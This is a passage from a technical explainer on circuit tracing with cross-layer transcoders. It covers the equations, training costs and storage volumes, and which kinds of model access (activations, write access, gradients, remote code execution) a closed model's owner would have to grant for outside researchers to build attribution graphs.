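# What Circuit Tracing with Cross-Layer Transcoders Needs from a Model, and Whether a Closed Model Could Provide It

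## What circuit tracing is and what a model interface can expose

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining a single output of a language model with a graph. Most of the nodes are features, which are internal quantities that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can name. The edges measure how much each feature raised or lowered other features and, ultimately, the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the current form of the method at the AI company Anthropic and its application to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

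Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the open model Qwen-3 14B a prompt that ended with "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continued with "an". The graph contained features for "accountant" that were active before the word had appeared in the text, and these fed other features that raised the score of "an". So the model had in some sense settled on the noun before it produced the article. Nobody could establish that from the text alone, since a model that merely guessed "an" would have produced the same word.

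Hanna and Ameisen could do this because they had the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on their own hardware. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives others access to the model only through an interface. What that interface would have to expose depends on which parts of the model the method uses.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer does its adding in two steps, attention and then the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out normalization, and writing $x$ for the residual stream at one position:

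$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Most importantly, each step only adds to the residual stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier steps wrote, and we can ask how much of the total came from each source.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads (the index $h$ above), and circuit tracing treats two parts of each head very differently. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier position, and the head recomputes it for every prompt. The OV matrix is the linear map that the head applies to the information it moves, and it stays the same for every prompt.

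The MLP acts on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it divides the stream by a number that depends on the input, called the normalization denominator. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

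The attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP neurons make a model's computation nonlinear, which complicates tracing an output back to its causes. Circuit tracing freezes the patterns and denominators at their values on the prompt being studied, but the MLPs need a more elaborate treatment.

### From neurons to transcoder features

Neurons make poor units for a graph because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that neurons are so often nonzero that it is hard to say when one is firing.

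A sparse dictionary is a second network, simple in design though often very large, that researchers train to re-express the model's internal vectors in better units. It takes in a vector $h$ from one place in the model and predicts a vector $h'$ at a target place:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is one feature. The function $f$ keeps the entries from going negative, and training pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The dictionary has far more features than $h$ has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it writes when it fires.

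People mostly work out what a feature means by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, but there are shortcuts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took a feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, a much-studied open model, and calculated which token embeddings would activate it most. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

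Three kinds of dictionary come up in this literature, and they differ in what they predict:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) predicts the same vector that it took in.
- A per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output.
- A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for any one MLP is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write to it.

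SAEs are older and more common, but circuit tracing does not use them because the connections they reveal across an MLP depend on the input. Suppose one SAE describes the vectors going into an MLP and another describes the vectors coming out. All of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between an incoming feature and an outgoing one. One can measure the connection on a particular input, for instance by taking a gradient, but the gradient changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with the surname case. An experiment on one sentence may establish that the Polish surname feature activated some later feature, but not whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish one fires.

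A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP, nonlinearity included. What feature $i$ contributes to a later feature $j$ at the same position, before $j$ applies its own activation function, is then just

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the transcoders alone, without running the model. Influence between positions goes through attention heads, and there the formula picks up the head's OV matrix, which is fixed, and its attention weight, which isn't.

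To test whether the swap makes features harder to interpret, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random transcoder features together with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, another open model, and judged each one without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and could not interpret 1 and 4 respectively. Because the sample is small and the inventors did the judging, the result suggests at most that transcoder features are no harder to interpret than SAE features, which is enough for the argument here.

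This 2024 work, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, introduced transcoder circuits. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their own graphs as essentially the same. They added the cross-layer design, a different pruning method, a better viewer, and nodes for the transcoder's errors. They also found the fixed products of limited use on their own, because with millions of features, a good share of even the largest products connect features that never fired together in the text they sampled. This is one reason most later work explains one prompt at a time.

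The argument for the cross-layer design is that it shortens the paths from input to output. Models often amplify the same information at layer after layer, and a PLT needs a new feature for each repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published for an analogy about capitals, the average path was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs of the same total size.

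However, a CLT has more decoder parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), by a factor of roughly half the number of layers in the model (about nine for an 18-layer model). A CLT may also hide real interactions between features. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing one another, which the original model may do too. Hanna and colleagues say CLTs are harder to train, and their library accepts both CLTs and PLTs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses PLTs for a model that takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to image generators.

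### The four stages

The work divides into four stages, and they ask very different things of the model.

The first step is to train the transcoders. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the inputs and outputs of the MLP at every layer, and fit the transcoders to that data. They do this once per model and reuse the transcoders for every graph they compute afterwards. Updating the model changes its activations, so researchers would presumably have to at least recheck the transcoders, and possibly retrain them.

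Replacing the MLPs with the trained features produces a replacement model that isn't accurate enough for studying individual prompts. With the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model, it picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easy cases. To make the graph for one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model specific to that prompt. It keeps the frozen attention patterns and denominators and adds an error term at each layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. With these errors added, it matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

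To get the edges, the researchers run a backward pass from each feature or logit they want to explain. A backward pass carries a direction at one point of the model back to all earlier points. These passes use stop-gradients to treat the frozen quantities and the MLP outputs as constants, so each pass gives every direct influence on one target. The resulting attribution graph shows what information the attention heads moved but doesn't explain why they attended to those positions.

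Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph is pruned and labelled to make it readable. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then name the remaining features and group similar ones into supernodes, which is slow and rather subjective. Pruning needs only the finished graph, but labelling needs a record of each feature's activations as the model processes a large collection of texts. Listing the tokens that a feature promotes also requires the unembedding matrix.

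The last stage is to check the graph by editing activations in the original model, because the replacement can match the original's output exactly on one prompt while computing it differently. The researcher changes a feature and sees whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features on either path, the score for "basketball" changed a lot and the features on the other path changed much less, as expected of parallel paths.

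Hanna and Ameisen ran the same sort of test on their planning features. Setting the features to zero made the Qwen models worse at choosing "an". On prompts where the models had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved the results, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a". They think this is because "a" is the models' default and takes little planning. That is plausible, but it means the evidence comes mostly from "an", the rarer word.

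### What an interface can grant

Writers on outside access to AI models usually classify it as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access fairly consistently means that one can send queries and see outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations.

Papers use "grey-box access" to mean different things. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of an interface that returns the output's probability along with the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses the term for limited access to internals, which can include hidden activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but no model internals. A researcher promised grey-box access might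 therefore receive the residual stream or only log files.

For circuit tracing it is clearer to name what actually crosses the interface. From least to most:

- Text. The researcher sends a prompt and gets a completion.
- Log-probabilities. The interface also returns the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, often only the top few. These show the end of the computation and nothing of the middle.
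- Read access. The researcher obtains internal activations, such as the residual stream, the MLP outputs or the attention patterns. It matters a good deal which of these the owner includes.
- Write access. The researcher can change activations during a run and let the rest of the computation continue from the changed values.
- Gradient access. The researcher can run backward passes. For circuit tracing, an ordinary gradient of the output is not enough: the passes have to start at chosen internal points, with stop-gradients in the right places.
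- Running the researcher's code on the owner's server. The weights stay put and the experiment travels.
- Holding the weights. The researcher can do everything above, on their own machines, for as long as they like.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built a public service, described in *NNsight and NDIF*, that runs researchers' code on servers hosting open models. They built it because commercial interfaces gave no activations or gradients and most researchers can't afford to host very large models. The user writes an experiment in ordinary Python, and the software turns it into a graph of operations, with "getters" that read values from the model's computation and "setters" that put values back. The server inserts these operations into its own run of the model and returns only what the user asked to save. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls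 this general arrangement "de facto white-box" access, meaning that an outsider can indirectly run arbitrary processes on the system without copying the parameters.

The order of the list is only approximate, because one kind of access can sometimes substitute for another. Early work on feature circuits avoided gradients by setting each active feature to zero in turn and rerunning the model, which needs only read and write access. But this requires one run per feature, which Hanna and colleagues say takes a lot of compute even for small models. The amount of access matters too. An owner willing to release the activations for one prompt may be unwilling to release them for the billions of tokens used to train a transcoder, although both count as read access. The questions for each of the four stages are therefore which kind of access it needs, how much of it, and whether a lesser kind could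 practically replace it.

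## Training the transcoders: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2

Training takes far more data out of the model than any later stage, because a transcoder has to learn from hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. But this data can be recorded without changing anything inside the model, so training needs one of the less intrusive kinds of access.

### The equations and the data they call for

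Ameisen and colleagues define a CLT one token at a time. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream entering the MLP at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ for that MLP's output, and $L$ for the number of layers. The CLT has a separate group of features for each layer, with activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU is the function that keeps most features at zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper from Google DeepMind, defines it as $z$ when $z$ is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts. The function therefore sets weak matches between the input and a feature's encoder vector to zero and leaves strong ones unchanged.

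The CLT's prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a 26-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has 24 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 26. Training adjusts all these matrices to minimise the sum of two losses, where $N$ is the number of features per layer:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

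The first term is the reconstruction error. The second roughly counts the active features. Because tanh is zero at zero and levels off at one, any clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss, however strongly it fires. The factor $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the combined length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

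The only quantities in these equations that come from the language model are $x^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, and read access to them is enough for training. The backward passes run through the transcoder to adjust its weights and stop at $x^\ell$, which is a recorded value. Training doesn't require editing the model's activations, computing gradients through the model, or reading its attention patterns or output probabilities.

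For each layer, the researcher needs the owner to provide the residual stream just before the MLP, and either the MLP's output or the stream just after it. If the owner provides the stream after the MLP, the researcher can subtract the stream before it to get the output. Providing the residual stream only once per layer would not be enough, because the difference between one layer and the next mixes what attention added with what the MLP added. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes its transcoders for the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in terms of the stream before and after each MLP.

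Normalization could also cause confusion. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's download page for the transcoders, describes the CLT inputs as the residual stream values just before each MLP, while McDougall and colleagues specify that a transcoder's input comes just after the normalization step. Anyone can settle such a question for an open-weight model by running it, but users of a closed model would depend on the documentation.

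A CLT also needs the activations of every layer for the same token, because features from all the earlier layers contribute to each prediction. PLTs for different layers can be trained separately on different text, so even an interface that exposed one layer at a time would support a full set of PLTs, if slowly.

After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries "end to end". They put the dictionary's reconstruction back into the running model, measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, and backpropagated through the model to reduce that shift. They aimed to favour features that matter for the model's predictions over features that merely help to reconstruct activations. This optional step requires write and gradient access as well as read access, but neither Ameisen and colleagues' losses nor the main Gemma Scope 2 training runs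 depend on it.

### Anthropic's training runs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total, and the largest run used about 3 billion tokens. Haiku's had between 300,000 and 30 million features, and the largest run used about 16 billion tokens. The research model had only been through pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, so they trained its CLTs only on pretraining text. Haiku had also been fine-tuned as an assistant, and they trained its CLTs on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning text.

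They shuffled the data token by token, and found that not shuffling made the results significantly worse. This is probably because neighbouring tokens in a document are similar, so an unshuffled batch covers only a narrow range of what the model does. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, got a similar effect on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base by holding activations in a buffer and sampling from it at random. They also threw out tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average size at any layer. Almost all of these were the first token of a sequence, which *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* also dropped because it made training unstable. An interface could support all of this if it let the researcher choose how to sample the data.

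Anthropic has not published how much compute the Haiku run used, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train CLTs for two open Google models. For Gemma 2 2B, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, it would take about 3,844 hours.

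The size of the CLT explains most of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026). Each feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, all of that length, so 2 million features have about 67 billion parameters, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself. At the usual six operations per parameter per training token, training on 1 billion tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, very close to the published estimate.

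Running Gemma 2 2B over the same billion tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations in total. That is between 1 and 2 percent of the computation needed to train the CLT. If the model were closed and an outsider paid for the training, the owner's part of the computation would be very small.

### How good the result is

Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs by running the whole replacement model, with attention working as usual. Each feature then reads a residual stream distorted by earlier substitutions, which never happens in training, so errors can build up from layer to layer. They counted how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's.

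The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only cases in which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, to avoid "boring" tokens. On these prompts, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's prediction 50 percent of the time. The figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. The match rate rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same number of features. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports 59 percent token accuracy for its best CLT, with 79 features active per token, and calls this consistent with Anthropic's results.

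The test also needs more access than the training does. Running the replacement model requires write access, because one has to overwrite the MLP outputs and let the real attention layers continue from there. Somebody with only read access could still measure the fraction of variance unexplained (the squared reconstruction error on fresh activations divided by the variance of those activations), but this isn't a very good guide to how well a transcoder will work for tracing. Zhuo and colleagues compared a JumpReLU CLT with a CLT that kept only the 10 strongest features at each layer. The JumpReLU version left more variance unexplained (32.2 percent against 27.6), yet it scored slightly higher on the share of influence in a graph that runs from the input to the output through features alone (0.589 against 0.577). They attribute this to the JumpReLU version having more active features per token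 (452 against 360), and so more paths.

### Storing the activations or computing them again

The volume of data follows from the shape of the model. For Gemma 2 2B, with two sites per layer (the MLP's input and its output) and two bytes per number:

$$26 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.24 \text{ MB per token}$$

A billion tokens therefore come to about 240 terabytes, whereas the text itself would take up a few gigabytes. The same calculation applies to two other open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* used 10 billion tokens for its PLTs.

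| Model | Layers × width | Per token | Training tokens | Total at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 × 2,048 | 0.13 MB | 300 million | 39 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 2,304 | 0.24 MB | 1 billion | 240 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 4,096 | 0.52 MB | 10 billion | 5.2 PB |

Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku or their width. Even if the model were as small as Gemma 2 2B, which is very unlikely, the activations for 16 billion tokens would take up 3.8 petabytes.

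Ameisen and colleagues stored their activations on a distributed file system and loaded them during training. They point out that collecting activations from all layers takes no more computation than collecting them from one, because the model has to run through its layers anyway, but network traffic grows with the number of layers.

The alternative is to compute activations as training needs them and then discard them. The choice depends mostly on how often one expects to reuse the data. *Gemma Scope* reports that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them once more. It gives three reasons to compute them on the fly instead: limited disk space, disks that are too slow, or knowing all the training settings in advance. Draye and colleagues also found storage faster once each activation was used several times.

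Researchers rarely know the right settings in advance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about 300 GPU-hours for training runs and sweeps over settings at a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, and about 140 for five transcoders on all layers. JumpReLU makes the search for settings harder because researchers can't predict how many features a given penalty will leave active. Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty designed to reach a fixed number of active features, but still ended up with too many. Their own method keeps a fixed number of features per token, which removes that search and might also make computing on the fly more attractive.

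Compressing the data also reduces storage. Draye and colleagues reduced each number to one byte and then applied ordinary file compression, which they report cut the stored data for Llama 3.2 1B from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The model's shape implies 39 terabytes for both sites at two bytes per number, so the 20-terabyte figure may cover only one site or assume a smaller format. They also report that the one-byte format introduces a 12.5 percent reconstruction error. Their CLTs fail to explain 20 to 30 percent of the variance, so if the two figures are on the same scale, the error from compression is not negligible.

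With a closed model, the owner would also have to send the activations to the researcher. For small models, this is more practical than it sounds. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry 240 terabytes in a little over two days, although 5.2 petabytes would take about seven weeks. If the owner instead computed the activations on the fly and streamed them, the researcher would have to receive about 640 megabytes per second for 17 hours to match the speed of the CLT-Forge run, and then repeat the whole transfer for the next setting.

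It would be far more sensible to send the training code to the activations. The finished CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes up about 134 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 2,000 times less than the data it was trained on. The model's owner would probably also prefer this because someone with activations in bulk could infer a good deal about the weights.

### Cross-layer or per-layer

CLTs and PLTs need the same activations in total, so the choice between them makes little difference to the owner of the model. But a CLT costs much more to train, because it has a decoder matrix for each pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer, while a PLT set has one per layer. For a 26-layer model, a CLT has 351 decoder matrices and a PLT set has 26.

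Ameisen and colleagues argue that CLTs are still worth using. With the same training compute, they found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others, because a CLT needs far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently, though they say other groups may find PLTs easier to build and still get interesting results. For a fixed number of GPUs, the two need the same amount of computation per GPU, but a CLT multiplies the data sent between GPUs by the number of layers, so a team without good networking would benefit less.

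Google DeepMind's choices suggest that depth is the main obstacle. Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes PLTs for every layer of every model, but CLTs only for the 270M and 1B sizes. McDougall and colleagues explain that the number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation unless special measures are taken. They wrote software that skips inactive features, so that computation grew roughly linearly, but still found that models spanning several layers took far more resources to train.

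They built their CLTs from PLTs they had already trained. They selected features layer by layer, starting with the earliest, and for each selected feature they excluded the most similar features in later layers, so that the CLT would not start with the same concept repeated at many depths. They then trained the combined model, gradually reducing the number of active features over 50,000 steps. This method is useful for anyone with limited access, since PLTs are easy to train in parallel and only the final phase needs all layers at once.

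Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the blog post announcing the release, reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. These totals exceed what circuit tracing for one model would require, because the suite covers ten models and includes sparse autoencoders at three sites per layer, which circuit tracing does not use. But they give a fair idea of the resources an owner might set aside to equip a whole family of models.

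*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the all-layer PLTs for attribution graphs. It suggests using about 16,000 features per layer rather than 262,000, because circuit work with wide dictionaries takes a lot of computation on the larger models. This advice is about limiting computation and doesn't imply that PLT graphs are better. McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds on Gemma 3 1B and found that the CLT graphs were sparser, as Anthropic had found.

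Since then, outside groups have made it possible to train CLTs with much less compute. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the early work, and Draye and colleagues built an open library for training CLTs. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer, about a million in total, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. That is 136 GPU-hours, well within the reach of a university group. They believe their library was the first open-source code to train a CLT for a model of that size.

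Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each token, their CLT picks the 360 features with the largest effect across all 36 layers, so layers that are hard to predict can use more of them. It left 27.1 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6 percent when every layer had its own 10 features per token. JumpReLU did clearly worse, and 41 percent of its features never fired. Because the number of active features is fixed, the GPUs can exchange just those features instead of full predictions. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested this sort of exchange but hadn't built it. On 128 GPUs, it cut the time for one training step from 1.03 seconds to 0.36. Even so, Zhuo and colleagues say the cost of each run kept them from trying larger sizes.

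Their CLT also has surprisingly few active features in the last layer, where on average fewer than one fires per token. Features that read earlier layers supply part of the prediction for that layer's MLP output, although the real MLP reads only its own input. A CLT can evidently predict an output while computing it partly in a different way from the model. This is the standing worry about CLTs and a good reason not to judge one by its reconstruction error.

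None of this shows how well a CLT would work on a current frontier model. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues describe is for Haiku, and the open CLTs discussed here go up to 8 billion parameters. CLTs also have more decoder parameters than PLTs, and the ratio grows with depth, from about 9 in Anthropic's 18-layer comparison to about 30 in a 60-layer model, so Anthropic's result at equal compute may not hold at that depth. PLTs are the safer choice for a large model if compute is limited.

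### Finding each feature's strongest examples

To label the features of a newly trained transcoder, researchers run the model over more text and save the passages that activate each feature most strongly. In CLT-Forge, each GPU takes a share of the features, computes their activations over, for example, 10 million tokens, and keeps a running list of the top passages for each feature. A language model can then write a short description of each feature from those passages.

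This also takes only read access, and to much less data. Finding a feature's activations requires the MLP inputs but not the outputs, so for Gemma 2 2B, 10 million tokens come to about 1.2 terabytes. However, the activations must come with their text, whereas training works just as well on shuffled pairs of vectors with no text attached. If the model's owner runs the encoders on its own servers, it only has to send back short passages with the feature's activation at each token.

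The amount of text limits which features one can label. A feature that fires once in a million tokens will appear about ten times in 10 million, which is barely enough to guess at a pattern, and rarer features may not appear at all. This is a problem for safety work, where the features of interest may well be rare.

Automatic descriptions also need checking. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature from passages that did and did not activate it. They then gave the model the explanation and asked it to pick out which passages in a mixed set would activate the feature. Features that fired less often tended to get better scores. Both steps happen after the text and activations have been collected, so they require nothing more from the model under study.

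### When the model changes

The best evidence on how well a dictionary still works after its model is updated comes from models fine-tuned for chat. *Gemma Scope* generated 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with two sets of sparse autoencoders, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. Replacing the chat model's activations with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoders did little harm to its predictions, only slightly more than using the chat model's autoencoders.

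The results were less encouraging for the share of variance unexplained. *Gemma Scope* suggests this may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how much the old features are used, and adds some new chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, an old dictionary would still work for most purposes but miss what the update had added, which a safety researcher might care about most.

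These were sparse autoencoders, though, and transcoders may well be more fragile. An autoencoder keeps working as long as the model's vectors still point in familiar directions. A transcoder also has to predict the MLP's output from those vectors, and an update can change that output without changing the directions.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained each base model's dictionaries further on responses from the chat model, instead of relying on them to transfer. They say this converges faster than starting again and makes it easier to compare features between the two versions. The owner of a closed model would have to provide new activations after each update, but presumably fewer than the first time.

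Checking whether existing transcoders still fit an updated model takes much less data and compute than retraining them. The evaluations in Gemma Scope 2 used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. For a model the shape of Gemma 2 2B, the MLP inputs and outputs for that text take up about half a terabyte, and measuring the unexplained variance on them requires only read access. But the researcher has to know when to run the check. If a developer updated its model without changing the version name, outsiders would be tracing new behaviour with old features, and they might mistake the resulting errors for facts about the model.

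## Computing one attribution graph: the acronym prompt

Tracing a short prompt with trained transcoders takes only a few megabytes of data from the model, compared with terabytes for training them. But tracing requires more kinds of access. In addition to the recorded activations used for training, it needs a way to compute how the model carries a vector from one place to another when parts of its computation are held fixed.

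Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably had to build the acronym from the words in the prompt.

### The graph for "DAG"

The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues give the letter features labels such as "say D_" and "say _A". These features activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the score of the final token, "dag" (the model's tokenizer marks capitals separately). Features that respond to being inside an acronym or just after an initial N also raise the score.

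The word features also have direct edges to the output. Along these edges, attention heads carry information from the word to the last position, and it reaches the output without passing through another MLP.

"National" has hardly any influence on the output. The prompt already contains the N, so the next letter the model has to produce is D. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" contributes mainly by affecting which positions the attention heads attend to, an effect these graphs leave out.

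The full graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Around a hundred features are active at each position, so a prompt of about eight tokens has several hundred feature nodes. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 layers with one error term per position, or about 136 error nodes. Each edge is a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another.

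### What to record from the model

The researcher first runs the prompt through the original model and records:

- The token embeddings.
- The input and output of every MLP at every position. The transcoder's encoders turn the inputs into feature activations, and the outputs are needed for the error terms.
- The attention pattern of every head.
- The normalization denominators before each attention step, before each MLP and before the unembedding.
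- The logit direction for each output token to be explained.

For the last item, Hanna and Ameisen take the unembedding vector for "dag" and subtract the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so the subtraction leaves only what favours "dag" over the average token. An owner who didn't want to release the whole unembedding matrix could calculate and send just this vector.

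For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the MLP inputs and outputs for eight tokens would take up about 2 megabytes. The attention patterns and normalization denominators add little for a prompt this short, although the patterns grow with the square of its length. If the interface returns the residual stream before normalization, a researcher who knows the normalization formula can calculate the denominators. The patterns are harder to calculate because they also require the attention heads' query and key weights.

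### Freezing attention and normalization

The researcher now has every value from the run, but has to divide credit for those values among the sources. To see what stands in the way, consider a single attention head. Its output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s} \alpha_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, \frac{x_s}{n_s}$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, $n_s$ is its normalization denominator, $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix. The matrix is fixed, but $\alpha_{ts}$ and $n_s$ both depend on the residual stream. A feature that writes to the stream therefore affects the output in three ways: it changes the information that the head moves, how much of it the head moves, and the number that divides it.

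These effects multiply one another. If one feature doubles the information at a position and another doubles the attention to it, the result is four times as large, and there is no unique way to divide the increase between them.

Freezing removes this problem by holding $\alpha_{ts}$ and $n_s$ constant at their values from the recorded run. The head then only multiplies the stream by fixed numbers and a fixed matrix, so it is linear. If two features write to the stream, the head's output is the sum of what it would produce from each one separately.

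The transcoder replaces the MLPs, the other nonlinear part. The researcher treats each of its active features as a separate source. The feature's own incoming edges show what made it active.

With these changes, only fixed linear operations lie between the output of one feature and the input of the next. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the features' own thresholds. The edges do not include this nonlinearity because they measure effects on a feature's preactivation, which is the weighted sum before the threshold is applied. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also freezes the features' activation functions, which makes everything linear around the recorded prompt but does not change the edges for a feature that is already active.

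### Adding the error terms

Transcoders don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

The error terms in the local replacement model add back the difference, so all later values, including the residual stream, feature activations and logits, match those of the original model.

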